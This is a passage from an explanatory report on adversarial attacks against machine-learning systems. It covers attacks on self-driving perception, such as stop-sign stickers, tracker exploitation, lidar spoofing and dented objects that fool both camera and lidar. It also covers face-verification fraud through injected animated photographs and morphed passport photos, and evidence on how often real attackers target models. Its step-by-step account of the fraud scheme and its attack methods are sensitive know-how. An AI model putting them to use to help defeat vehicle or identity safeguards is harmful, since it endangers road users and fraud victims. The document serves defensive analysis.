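5. Control software steers, accelerates and brakes.

Fooling the detector in one frame usually changes nothing, because the tracker starts following an object only after several detections in a row and drops it only after a long gap without detections (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019, *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*). With commonly recommended settings and 30 frames a second, these thresholds are 6 and 60 frames, so a sticker that hides a stop sign has to work for two seconds. If it worked on 98% of frames, independently, it would have about a 30% chance of hiding the sign for all 60 frames. The best road test that Jia and colleagues knew of had a success rate of 72%.

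The tracker can also make a small error worse. Jia and colleagues altered video frames so that the detector drew a vehicle's box slightly to one side, which the tracker treated as movement. Once the detector placed the box correctly again, the vehicle no longer matched its old track, which could continue in the wrong direction for another two seconds. A parked car could so appear to pull out and cause an emergency stop. On 20 recorded clips, altering three frames in a row succeeded nearly every time, while attacks that only hid the object succeeded at most 25% of the time. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a similar attack in which fixed camouflage on a vehicle makes the detector misplace it. The later stages treat the error as the vehicle cutting in, and the victim's car brakes.

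*SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) surveys 121 papers to trace how such errors spread or die out. In lidar spoofing, one of its examples, an attacker uses laser pulses to make the lidar detect points that aren't there. A fake obstacle right in front of the car would make it brake hard, but creating one within five metres of a modern lidar is difficult. A fake vehicle moving at a medium distance is more practical, because the prediction software can extend its path into the car's.

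### Does the car stop at the sign?

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how often published attacks on stop signs make a car break the law. They printed altered signs, filmed them beside a real road at distances from 45 to 4 metres, and recorded how often four detectors found the sign at each distance. They then simulated a car approaching at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, with detections failing at the measured rates.

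The most effective attack hid the sign 71% of the time, averaged over all distances. None of the attacks made the car run a stop sign. They worked mainly when the sign was far away, and the tracker picked it up before the car needed to brake.

The 71% figure is misleading because the detector in that test, YOLO v2, never found even an unaltered sign more than 20 metres away. Averaged over the same distances, it missed the unaltered sign about 66% of the time, so the attack added only five percentage points.

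Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work at distances between the point where the detector can first find the sign and the point where the car must start braking. The table shows the results for three detectors, excluding speeds at which the car didn't always stop for an unaltered sign.

| Detector | Sign hidden, original attack | Violations, original attack | Sign hidden, redesigned attack | Violations, redesigned attack |
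|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% | 87.8% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 0% | 70.4% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0% | 62.3% | 10% at 25 mph (after extra tuning), 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

A detector's average error rate is a poor predictor of what the car will do. One attack hid the sign 71% of the time but caused no violations, while another hid it 62% of the time and caused a violation in every run at 35 mph.

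Each percentage comes from only ten runs. The simulator dropped detections at random, so long gaps were rarer than they would be if glare or a bad angle spoiled many frames in a row. The original attacks might therefore cause some violations on a real road. In the same kind of simulation, a published attack that used a printed T-shirt led to collisions with pedestrians in about 47% of runs, and the redesigned version did so in about 82%.

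Braking harder helped against the original attacks. At 35 mph, the original attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in 20% of runs with one set of tracker settings and 50% with another when the car braked gently, but in none with either when it braked hard. The redesigned attack still succeeded in about 98% of runs across all the settings tested, so harder braking gives little protection against an adaptive attacker. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the gap between detector errors and driving errors as a main reason to test attacks on physical vehicles.

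Some newer systems use a single neural network to turn camera images directly into a planned path, with no separate tracker to absorb errors. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested four such planners on recorded drives. When the attacker could alter the pixels of every frame separately, the collision rate was 38.4%. With one fixed patch, which is closer to what someone could put beside a road, it was 13.6%. A patch with a random texture had no systematic effect.

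### Cars that remember signs

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. In work presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025, researchers tried attacks from academic research on commercial sign-recognition systems and had much less success overall than they expected. They concluded that one major reason may be that these systems commonly continue to treat a sign as present once they have recognised it, even if the camera no longer detects it.

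When a driving system remembers the signs it detects, it is harder for an attacker to hide a real sign but easier to plant a false one. If the camera gets ten independent looks at a sign as the car approaches, an attack that hides the sign in 90% of looks hides it in all ten only 35% of the time. But a false sign that fools the system in 10% of looks will be detected at least once, and so enter its memory, 65% of the time.

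The carmaker could require three successful looks before the system remembers a sign. The false sign would then succeed only 7% of the time, but the hiding attack would succeed 93%. Real looks aren't independent, so the figures would differ, but the trade-off would remain. The better choice depends on the sign, because missing a stop sign is usually more dangerous than stopping at a false one, but obeying a false sign that raises the speed limit is more dangerous than missing a real one.

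The same researchers developed new measures of success that account for memory, and some of their findings contradict earlier claims about these attacks. Counting fooled frames generally overstates the danger of hiding attacks and understates the danger of false signs.

### One object that fools two sensors

A second sensor seems like a good check on the first, because stickers that confuse a camera hardly affect a lidar, which measures shape, and laser pulses aimed at a lidar needn't fool a camera. Cao and colleagues write that researchers widely regarded combining sensors as a general defence because they assumed an attacker couldn't fool every sensor at once.

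They challenged this assumption by changing an object's shape, which affects both camera and lidar. They started with computer models of a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car, and searched for small dents and bulges that would make the detectors miss the object. They tested the altered shapes on camera and lidar models from two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI. An attack counted as a success only if both models missed the object, so no rule for combining their outputs could have detected it.

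- In 100 recorded road scenes for each combination of models, the altered cone and bench succeeded every time and the toy car succeeded 91–97% of the time. Random dents of a similar size made a cone disappear only 8% of the time.
- A lidar on a real car detected a full-size altered cube in 1 of 108 frames. It detected an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99.
- On a miniature road, a printed cone escaped both sensors in 18 of 20 positions. The system detected an ordinary cone in 19 of them.
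- In simulation, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the ordinary cone in all 100.

The attacker needed white-box access to the models, along with camera images and lidar scans of the chosen road. An object made for one combination of models fooled another about 75% of the time. Cao and colleagues did not try the full attack on a real self-driving car because of the cost and danger. They tested only systems that use fixed rules to combine the outputs of separate camera and lidar models.

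The two sensors failed together because the attacker supplied the object both measured. They use different physics, but one change to the object's shape altered both measurements. In the simulated drives, both models missed the cone in every frame, so the second model added no protection. As with the face and fingerprint checks, multiplying the two failure rates would have badly underestimated the risk.

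Adding radar might make the attack harder, but Cao and colleagues expect that changing an object's shape could affect radar too. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 attack that used a single object against camera, lidar and radar. Attackers may also have less need for white-box access. *Agent-OBJ* (November 2026) designs deceptive objects using only the confidence scores that detectors return, and reports that they work against both camera-only and camera-lidar systems.

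### Fooling the combination through one sensor

An attacker can sometimes fool a driving system without fooling every sensor. Many systems combine camera and lidar data inside one neural network, which can be more accurate than comparing separate predictions from each sensor. But the network may rely mostly on one sensor, just as Akhtar's weighted sum relied mostly on the fingerprint.

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) made a car undetectable to a lidar-camera fusion network by adding a limited number of points to the lidar data, without changing the camera image. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) presents an attack through the camera alone, although the camera usually contributes less than the lidar to these networks. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes a black-box attack that spoofed only the lidar and defeated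 all eight algorithms tested, some of which also used a camera.

Separate models at least let the car detect when they disagree, but its designers still have to decide what it should do then. Braking when either sensor detects an obstacle makes obstacles harder to hide but sudden stops easier to cause, and braking only when both agree has the opposite effect. An ad blocker that combines two methods involves the same trade-off.

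A separate emergency brake with its own radar or ultrasonic sensors could catch some of the remaining failures. Cao and colleagues doubt that it would be enough, citing a test in which the emergency braking systems in popular cars failed to avoid crashes 60% of the time. Even a successful emergency stop can cause a rear-end collision.

Nearly all this evidence comes from models and simulations. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' perception and found that few examined combined sensors and that real-world testing was limited. Their own demonstration, which combined infrared light with lidar spoofing to create phantom objects, was simulated. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026) describes itself as the first systematic test of attacks on camera-radar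 systems. It simulates eight camera attacks and three radar attacks on recorded data. There is therefore good evidence that attackers can fool models that combine sensors, but much less about how a commercial car would respond.

### Maps, restricted areas and lower speeds

A map of known signs is better evidence than a second view of the same sign, because an attacker can't change the map by putting something beside the road. In one attack route that Zhang and colleagues trace, a false camera detection leads to a traffic violation only if the car has no map data.

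The map has to come from somewhere other than the car's current view. Some cars build a map as they drive, and Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that corrupted such a map with a single flashlight or patch at the roadside. The car also has to determine its position. Zhang and colleagues describe another attack in which false satellite signals, sent at the right moments, overrode the car's other position data and took it off the road. This attack is harder than placing a sticker because false signals are usually accurate only to within metres and most cars also estimate their position from other sensors.

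Maps also go out of date. Suppose one sign in a thousand has changed since the last survey, and one in a million is under attack. Outdated maps would then cause about a thousand mismatches between the camera and the map for every one caused by an attack. If a car called for human help at every mismatch, nearly all the calls would be about roadworks and new signs.

A simpler rule is to follow the map or the camera, whichever calls for more caution. The car would stop if either showed a stop sign, and would obey the lower of two speed limits. A false sign could then slow the car down but not speed it up. If a town has removed a stop sign that the map still shows, the car will stop where the driver behind doesn't expect it to. And if the town has lowered a speed limit but the map still shows the old one, the car will follow the higher limit when someone hides the new sign.

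An operator can reduce these errors by letting the car drive itself only in areas with a recent map, and by closing a road to it when roadworks begin. The car then needs a fallback at the edge of the permitted area, such as a safe place to stop or a driver ready to take over.

The operator can also limit the car's speed. A slower car can start braking closer to a sign, where attacks generally work less well. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, slowing from 35 to 25 mph cut violations from 100% to 10% with YOLO v5, though YOLO v2 still failed every time at 25 mph.

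Maps and lower speeds would not have helped much against the altered traffic cone. A map of permanent signs doesn't show a newly placed cone. Neither model detected the cone at any distance, so the simulated Apollo car hit it even at 30 kilometres per hour (about 19 mph).

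## Case reports of fraud against face verification

Researchers have tested attacks on driving systems mostly in simulation, but criminals have attacked face verification for money. Court and news reports of these frauds include details that laboratory experiments leave out, such as what an attack costs and what the attacker does after passing the check.

### The Shanghai invoice case

The best-known case is the Chinese tax fraud, which Raff and colleagues describe as the theft of $77 million from a government office that checked faces before paying invoices. Chinese reports describe a different scheme. The fullest account is by Lan (2021), in *“Face-Recognition Cracking” Becomes a Black-Market Industry*, a report for the Xinhua Daily Telegraph:

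1. Gang members bought high-resolution photographs of strangers, together with their identity-card details, for 30 yuan (about $4.60) each.
2. They animated each photograph to make a video in which the face nodded, blinked and opened its mouth.
3. A government platform for registering companies asked for a live face. A modified phone sent the video in place of the camera's picture, and the platform accepted it. The gang now had a shell company in a stranger's name.
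4. The gang also got past the face check in an app that manages companies' electronic business licences. It then added a person of its own choosing who could use the licence.
5. The shell companies issued tax invoices for sales that had never happened.

Businesses buy fake invoices to invent expenses and pay less tax. According to Lan, the gang's invoices totalled more than 500 million yuan including tax, which the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* converts to $76.2 million. The gang didn't collect this amount, and the government didn't pay it.

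None of these reports gives the gang's earnings. If its customers paid a hypothetical 2% of each invoice's face value, the gang earned about $1.5 million on invoices totaling $77 million. Some sources have repeated the total as if it were the gang's earnings. For example, AVID (2023), a database of AI failures, records that the fraudsters collected $77 million.

Shanghai prosecutors charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had been operating since 2018, according to the South China Morning Post. Yuan (2021), in *Hongkou Prosecutors Report New Types of Personal-Information Crime*, adds that the people who broke the face checks faced criminal liability for misusing personal information, but does not report any prison terms or other penalties. These people had sold the same service to other customers, for apps that handle payments, security and government business.

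The service was cheap. Suspects told investigators that they charged 25 to 300 yuan (about $4 to $46) per job. A seller in an online group offered Lan a phone already modified to skip face checks for 1,650 yuan (about $250). These prices are all lower than the invented $300 cost of fooling the face match in the refund office example.

### Which remedies would have worked?

The face model may not have made a mistake in this case. The video showed the face of the person whose identity the gang was using, so "match" was the correct output. The platform wrongly treated the video as live camera footage, and a robust model would not have prevented this error.

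Lan also describes an attack that a robust model might resist. Researchers at RealAI, a company with roots at Tsinghua University, used one photograph to design a pair of glasses that unlocked 19 models of smartphone within 15 minutes. The glasses also got past more than ten financial and government apps. RealAI has a commercial interest in publicising such results. The gang didn't need special glasses while an animated photograph worked, but evasion attacks will become more attractive if the apps start to block injected video.

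Raff and colleagues propose fingerprints, in-person registration and a cryptographic key. These might have stopped the gang, depending on who controls the equipment and how people get the key.

| Remedy | Could the gang still use bought photographs? | What it could try next |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint check on the applicant's own phone | Yes, because the phone only recognises fingers its owner has enrolled | Nothing else needed |
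| Fingerprint taken at a counter and compared with an official record | No | Fake fingerprints, or people paid to register companies in their own names |
| Registration in person | No | Lookalikes, paid stand-ins or a corrupt clerk |
| Key issued after a face check on a phone | Yes | Nothing else needed |
| Key issued in person | No | Stolen or borrowed keys |
| Limit on the invoices a new company may issue | Yes, but each company earns less | More companies |

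Shanghai's company registrar, the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation, already used a kind of key. Its online service required an encrypted digital signature, as well as checking identity-card details and scanning the applicant's face. In April 2021, two weeks after Lan's article, the registrar told a local legislator who had complained about companies registered with stolen identities that these three checks together "in theory" ruled out impersonation (*Reply to Proposal No. 0369*, 2021).

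The reply doesn't mention the invoice case, so the gang may not have faced all three checks. But a digital signature adds little if an applicant can get one by passing the face scan. The electronic business licences had this weakness. The gang obtained them by beating another face check, so the licences gave no independent evidence of who was using them.

Registration in person would have been the most effective of the three remedies, because it would have made a 30-yuan photograph useless. It would not have stopped fake invoices altogether. Yicai Global's *Tax, Finance Experts Suspected as Shanghai Cracks USD830 Million Fake Invoices Case* describes a scheme involving roughly 5.6 billion yuan, about eleven times as much. The main suspects were finance and tax professionals, and the article mentions no forged faces. The authorities found the scheme by analysing tax data. Because this method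 examines how companies use their invoices, it can catch a shell company whether its registered owner is a stranger, a paid stand-in or the fraudster himself.

### What Shanghai changed

In the same reply, the registrar explained that the law gave it no basis for requiring shareholders to appear in person, and that it had to register any company whose application was complete and in the correct form. Since September 2019, even people who brought paper applications to the counter had needed to verify themselves in a phone app, so the applicant's phone recorded the face although the registrar had staff at the counter.

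Shanghai replaced its verification apps on 1 January 2024 to reduce the risk of impersonation, according to the city's *Notice on the New Identity-Verification System for Registration* (2024). The new system still uses face recognition. A successful check is valid for 20 days when the applicant files at a counter, which limits how long a fraudster can wait before using it. People who, for special reasons, can't pass the check may come in person with their identity documents or send a representative with a notarised authorisation.

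The national *Provisions on Preventing and Handling False Company Registrations* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2024) also require registrars to verify people by face recognition or similar means. Neither document mentions the invoice case or explains how the software deals with modified phones. The new system may block injected video, but the applicant still controls the camera.

### A camera that Windows shouldn't have trusted

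Windows Hello, which unlocks a computer when it recognises the owner's face, had a camera-injection flaw. Microsoft's *KB5005478—Windows Hello CVE-2021-34466* (2021) explains that an attacker could connect a device that posed as a camera and supplied infrared images of the owner, which Windows treated as live. The attacker needed physical access to the computer. Microsoft's *Windows Hello Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2021) lists no known use by criminals and rates exploitation as "less likely".

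Microsoft's fix, a July 2021 update, makes Windows accept face images only from trusted cameras. Windows automatically trusts the camera with which a new user first registers her face, while existing users had to enter their PIN once. Owners can also block all external cameras from Windows Hello and still use them for video calls. Microsoft recommends that people who travel with an external camera and might lose their computer consider this, which suggests that the basic fix leaves some risk.

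The fix relies on the owner having the computer before the attacker does. She chooses a trusted camera during that time, and a later thief has to imitate that camera or find another way in. The Shanghai platform could not rely on this, because the fraudster owned the phone from the start and any camera set as trusted at registration would have been his.

An app on a stranger's phone therefore needs evidence that the phone's owner can't easily forge. Microsoft's Enhanced Sign-in Security does something similar with special hardware, drivers and firmware that the manufacturer installs. In an interview with Lan, Cao Liang, a security expert at the technology company H3C, suggested that phone makers build in a security module to stop people from bypassing the camera. Such a module would make injection harder, but it would exclude people with older phones unless the office offered them another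 option. It also wouldn't stop someone from pointing a genuine camera at a good screen or mask, so the office would still need to detect presentation attacks.

### Later cases and missing totals

Chinese courts and police have since reported several more frauds of this kind:

- In Nanjing, a man bought the personal data of 1.95 million people and used face-swapping software to enter 23 accounts on a financial platform. He stole 15,996 yuan, about 700 yuan per victim, and received four and a half years in prison, according to the OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025).
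- In Qingdao, police broke up a network that had made more than 50,000 fake face videos for opening accounts and running scams, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026).
- In Changsha, a student used AI-generated face videos and authentication codes to reset victims' payment passwords. The court sentenced him to 22 months, as The Asia Business Daily's *Stole 10 Million Won with a Single Photo* reports.

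The Nanjing and Qingdao accounts come from machine-written summaries in the OECD's incident monitor, so their details may be inaccurate. The Qingdao figure is the number of videos, not the number of successful frauds.

Stronger face checks wouldn't necessarily help when the victim cooperates. Caixin's *The Heated Fight Against Facial Recognition Scams* (2022) describes how a Beijing woman named Li lost 430,000 yuan in June 2021. A caller posing as a police officer persuaded her to move her savings into a newly opened account, and scammers emptied it within minutes, even though the bank was supposed to verify transfers by face recognition. A delay on large payments from new accounts would have given Li time to ask somebody about the call, regardless of how the scammers passed the face check.

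Official bodies publish cases more readily than totals. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, warned in November 2024 that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfake fraud since 2023, but it gave no figure for the increase. Shanghai's registrar reports that the city's police took on 1,360 cases involving identity cards in 2019 and 672 in 2020. Those cases include every kind of misuse, and most may have had nothing to do with faces. The pandemic could explain part of the fall.

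Case reports can't supply the missing rates. The Nanjing man's 23 successes would mean that the platform failed 46% of the time if he tried 50 accounts, but less than 0.05% of the time if he tried 50,000. The report of his conviction would read the same either way. A fraudster who gives up when an office asks him to come in leaves no record, and neither does one who succeeds unnoticed. The cases show that cheap injection attacks have worked against real services, but not how many attacks supervised capture prevents.

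### One photograph that matches two people

Passports offer the clearest case for supervised capture, because applicants in many countries have long been able to bring their own photographs. Face morphing exploits this by blending photographs of two people into one picture that resembles both. The person with a clean record applies for a passport with the blended picture, and the other, who may be on a wanted list, can then travel on that passport.

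Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni demonstrated the attack in *The Magic Passport* (2014). They morphed pairs of faces with ordinary image-editing software, and two commercial face-recognition programs matched the morphs to both people. In 2018 the German activist group Peng! said it had obtained a genuine passport with a photo that blended the faces of one of its members and Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign-policy chief.

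A little geometry helps explain why a better face model doesn't solve the problem. Many models convert a face into a direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and score two faces by the cosine of the angle between their directions. If two people's directions are $\theta$ apart, a picture exactly halfway between them has a score of

$$\cos\left(\frac{\theta}{2}\right)$$

with each. A good model places strangers roughly at right angles, so their own score is about 0. But the halfway picture scores $\cos 45^\circ \approx 0.71$ with both of them. If the border system accepts scores above 0.5, say, both people pass. Raising the threshold above 0.71 would stop this ideal morph, but it would also stop some honest travellers whose photographs are several years old. Real morphs blend pixels and not directions, so they usually land less neatly in the middle. Choosing two people who look alike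 makes the blend easier.

Single-image morph detectors examine only the submitted photograph, looking for signs such as traces of blending. Two-image detectors also compare it with another picture of the person, taken under trusted conditions. NIST, the US standards institute, reported in August 2025 that single-image detectors could catch up to 100% of morphs, with one false alarm per hundred genuine photographs, if they had been trained on morphs made with the same software. With unfamiliar software, they could catch well below 40%. Two-image detectors were more consistent, catching 72% to 90%.

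Progress since then looks modest. In Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* (May 2026), NIST's Mei Ngan cites a leading two-image detector that catches about 72% of morphs at the same false-alarm rate. New kinds of morph remain difficult for single-image detectors. NIST has also begun to test "demorphing" software, which tries to recover the original faces from a blend, according to its *FATE MORPH* page.

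A false-alarm rate of 1% is high for a passport office. If one application in 10,000 contains a morph, then out of a million applications the detector would catch 72 of the 100 morphs and wrongly flag about 10,000 honest people. Only one alarm in 140 would be real. Ngan suggests running detectors in the background for now and investigating flagged cases afterwards, which spares honest applicants an accusation but may let a morph through.

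### Taking the picture at the office

An applicant can't submit a morph if the passport office takes the photograph itself. NIST's guidance, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), concludes that such trusted capture greatly reduces the threat, and recommends detection software for organisations that can't arrange it.

The better detectors compare two images, so they need a trusted second picture. A passport office that can take one when somebody applies may as well print it in the passport and skip the detector. Two-image detection makes more sense at a border, where the system can compare a live picture of the traveller with a photograph that another country accepted years ago.

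Germany stopped accepting printed photographs for passports and identity cards in May 2025, though offices without the new equipment had until the end of July to switch. Applicants can have the picture taken at the office for six euros or go to a registered photographer, who sends it to the office through an encrypted service. The interior ministry originally wanted only the offices to take photographs, but it gave way after photographers objected.

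The compromise saved photographers' business and gives applicants more choice, but sacrifices some security. An applicant can no longer alter the file between the studio and the office, but a dishonest photographer, or someone who broke into a photographer's account, could still send a morph. Because photographers are registered, investigators can at least trace a suspicious picture to the studio that sent it. An office camera removes the photographer from the process, although the office must then trust its own staff.

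The new rules also work slowly because adult German passports are usually valid for ten years. A morph that an office accepted in early 2025 could remain in use until 2035. Border detectors will be useful until then, and for longer with passports from countries that still accept applicants' own pictures.

### What the US guidelines ask for

Passport offices can require a visit because people renew so rarely, but most online services can't. NIST's 2025 Digital Identity Guidelines (SP 800-63-4) for US government services include measures meant to secure remote checks as well as in-person ones.

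The guidelines treat presentation attacks and injection separately. To counter presentation attacks, a service that compares faces remotely should test whether a live person is in front of the camera. To counter injection, it should look for evidence that the picture comes from a genuine sensor, such as by checking for virtual cameras and modified devices, and examine the picture for signs of forgery. A liveness test would probably not have been enough in Shanghai, where the fake videos already blinked and nodded on request. Checks on the phone address the gang's method more directly, but a seller of modified phones can buy the same app and test new modifications against it.

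At the highest of the three assurance levels, the guidelines require an on-site session with a trained staff member, and the service must collect a biometric, such as a face or fingerprint. The staff member can be in the room or can supervise over a link while the applicant uses a kiosk. Because the service controls the kiosk's camera, an attacker can't use a modified phone, and one employee can supervise kiosks in several distant towns, but someone still has to protect each kiosk against tampering.

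The middle level doesn't require a face match. A service can, for example, send a code to an address it has confirmed through other records. The guidelines also allow trusted referees, trained staff who can help applicants who lack the usual documents, and people who can vouch for an applicant. These routes matter for honest users, but fraudsters can try them too.

### Who pays for the supervision

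Shanghai's registrar had promoted online registration as a service without meetings or trips. Suppose a trip to the refund office costs a claimant $20 in time and fares. In the earlier example, fraud cost the office about $5 per claim, so requiring a visit for every claim would cost far more than it saved. But if the claimant collects a key on one visit and uses it for ten claims, the trip costs $2 per claim. In-person registration is therefore much cheaper than in-person verification, as long as people keep their keys.

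The burden of a visit can differ greatly from the average. A city resident may have a short walk, while a villager may lose a day's pay. Shanghai's notarised authorisation helps people who can't travel at all, but it moves the identity check to the notary, who has to do it at least as carefully.

Fingerprint checks exclude a different group, because illness, injury and years of manual work can leave people without readable prints. EU passport law exempts people who physically can't give fingerprints, as well as children under 12. An exemption is necessary, but the office should check the reason for it in person.

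Supervised capture also gives more power to staff. A corrupt clerk can take a high-quality photograph of a fraudster and attach it to somebody else's name. Later face checks will then tend to accept the fraudster and reject the real person. The office can make bribery harder by having a second, randomly chosen employee approve each new record and by re-examining a sample of registrations. This takes staff time, and in a small office the two employees may be friends, which makes collusion easier.

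When a check fails to stop an impostor, the person whose identity he used has to do much of the work of undoing the fraud. In Chongqing, people who discover that a company has been registered in their name with a stolen identity must apply to the office that registered it, which investigates and may cancel the registration or refuse (Chongqing Administration for Market Regulation, 2025). A cost model that counts only the office's own losses omits this work, so it will tend to undervalue supervision.

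Password recovery can undo all of this spending. In Shanghai's earlier registration app, users who had forgotten their password could set a new one by entering their name and identity number and scanning their face, according to the *Guide to Real-Name Verification for Company Registration*. Anyone with a modified phone, a bought photograph and the details sold with it could have tried this. The password added no protection against such a fraudster, because a face scan could replace it. The student in Changsha used a similar reset route to take over payment accounts.

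An office that issues keys in person should also replace them in person, or at least delay activating a replacement and warn the owner at an address already on file. This will lock some honest people out of their accounts for a few days.

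## Surveys and incident counts on how often the model is the target

The Shanghai gang beat a face check without having to fool the face model. If most attackers work this way, a system's owner can usually prioritize gates, cameras and payment limits over a robust model. Raff and colleagues think most attackers do work this way, because they usually have easier options than a white-box attack. For example, a malware author can get past antivirus programs without machine learning by using "packing" tools that disguise a program's contents.

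The evidence for this claim comes from a few companies' data, collections of publicised incidents, and surveys of people who build models. No one has measured what share of attacks target a model.

### What phishers do to a detector

Many of the strongest evasion attacks in research papers depend on calculating a gradient, which shows an attacker which small changes to an input will move a model's output the most. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, for cases of criminals calculating gradients and found none.

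They then asked a security company for data from its deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were simply unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

These pages still confused the model, so the study is much stronger evidence that attackers use simple methods than that they don't attack the model. This distinction affects the choice of defence, because adversarial training against tiny pixel changes may not help a detector handle a page whose whole layout is new. A second check based on other evidence, such as the age of the web address, might help more.

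The sample also excluded pages that the detector was sure about, so an attack that made the detector confident a page was harmless would never have reached the experts. The sample was small, too. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* offers screenshots of 100 evasive pages. Even if these were a random sample and the researchers could recognise every calculated attack, finding none in 100 would show only that such attacks probably made up less than 3% of the total.

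Apruzzese and colleagues claim less in the paper than in its title. They write that attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)", and they call for forensic methods that could show whether attackers do.

Other researchers have since restated the finding for network intrusion detection, where a model is used to check traffic for signs of a break-in. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can't see such a model's gradients and usually can't query it, so blind changes to the traffic are more practical. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) takes a similar view. Both cite Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of real cases rather than searching for cases themselves.

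Attackers can also search systematically without gradients. Nasr and colleagues, who attacked Gmail's file-type model, point out that a criminal could try random changes and keep the ones that work best.

### Time costs more than queries

Facebook's spam detector shows why a criminal might gain little from studying a model. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, it has four layers, each mixing machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks at scale, including attempts to learn about the system through repeated queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system doesn't respond at once, so a spammer may not know which action got him blocked, or even that a model was involved. The researchers say getting past all the layers takes a huge effort, but they don't publish the share of spam that does.

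They also studied a 2021 competition in which teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last of the top four to submit. The third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal paid by results might well prefer the third-placed team's method.

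Research papers seldom measure this kind of cost. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

### Eight publicised cases

Raff and colleagues looked at individual cases. They counted an attack as "real-world" if somebody carried it out with malicious intent against an organisation outside academia. Most of their cases came from ATLAS, which MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs as a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They dropped any case that had no other detailed account, and any that people had carried out without algorithms, such as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. They then added some well-known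 papers whose authors had described their attacks as practical or real-world, which brought the total to eight.

They give six reasons to doubt that a case shows a real threat:

- The attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal.
- The attack wouldn't give a real attacker what he wants.
- The defender could largely prevent it with existing methods from outside machine learning.
- It took place in a purely academic setting, with curated data and no complete system.
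- Academics attacked a real or realistic system without malice, and it isn't clear who else would want to.
- A third party reported the weakness to the owner, who fixed it. Criminals had the means and a motive, but nobody has confirmed that they used it.

| Case | Reasons for doubt | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance's antivirus program | Reported to the maker | Robust model |
| Copying a translation service's model | Academic setting, no malice, little to gain | None |
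| Leaked data and code from a face-recognition service | Reported to the owner | Robust model, plus original data kept offline and answers limited to match or no match |
| Sticker on a hat that defeats face recognition | Academic setting, little to gain, easier alternative | Cropping, a changing threshold or a human check |
| Proofpoint's mail filter | Little to gain, reported to the maker | None, because other parts of the filter still worked |
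| Tax-invoice fraud | Other defences available | Fingerprints, registration in person or a cryptographic key |
| Bing's alleged copying of Google's search results | None | None |
| Sound that defeats speaker verification | Academic setting, other defences available, little to gain | Accept only registered devices |

Of the eight cases, only the invoice fraud and the Bing dispute involved someone accused of acting for gain, and neither involved a calculated change to an input. The invoice fraud gang animated photographs, and Raff and colleagues say that neither side of the Bing dispute needed machine learning. So none of the eight cases involved a criminal known to have used the kind of evasion attack that robust models are built to resist.

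This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because of the selection rules. Raff and colleagues left out manual attacks, which removed the simple methods that Apruzzese and colleagues found to be common. Some of the reasons for doubt also concern who carried out the attack and have little bearing on whether a criminal could repeat it.

Other judgements depend on what the attacker wants. Raff and colleagues dismiss the translation attack because it copied one language pair, and copying a service with over 100 languages would require more than 5,000 such attacks. But a competitor who sells only English–German translation would need to copy only one pair.

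### Who still needs a robust model

Raff and colleagues recommend a robust model only for Cylance and the face-recognition service, where attackers could get white-box access. They also argue that governments, banks and suppliers of models should make robustness a priority. Governments face attacks from other states, which have the resources to try many kinds of attack at once. Banks offer high rewards, so attacks on them never stop. An attacker can reach all of a successful supplier's customers through the supplier.

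These additions are based on reasoning about attackers' resources and motives, because none of the eight cases involves a state or a bank robber evading a model.

They advise such organisations to list the plausible attacks on each model and build robust versions of the models most at risk. A defence built with knowledge of the particular problem can be cheaper and stronger than a general-purpose one. They also recommend changes in process, and suggest Microsoft could have had a person review Tay's updates before they went live.

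Raff and colleagues want every company to include robustness in its long-term plan, even if it isn't urgent now, because a company that keeps improving its ordinary security will eventually leave the model as the easiest thing to attack.

### Asking the people who build models

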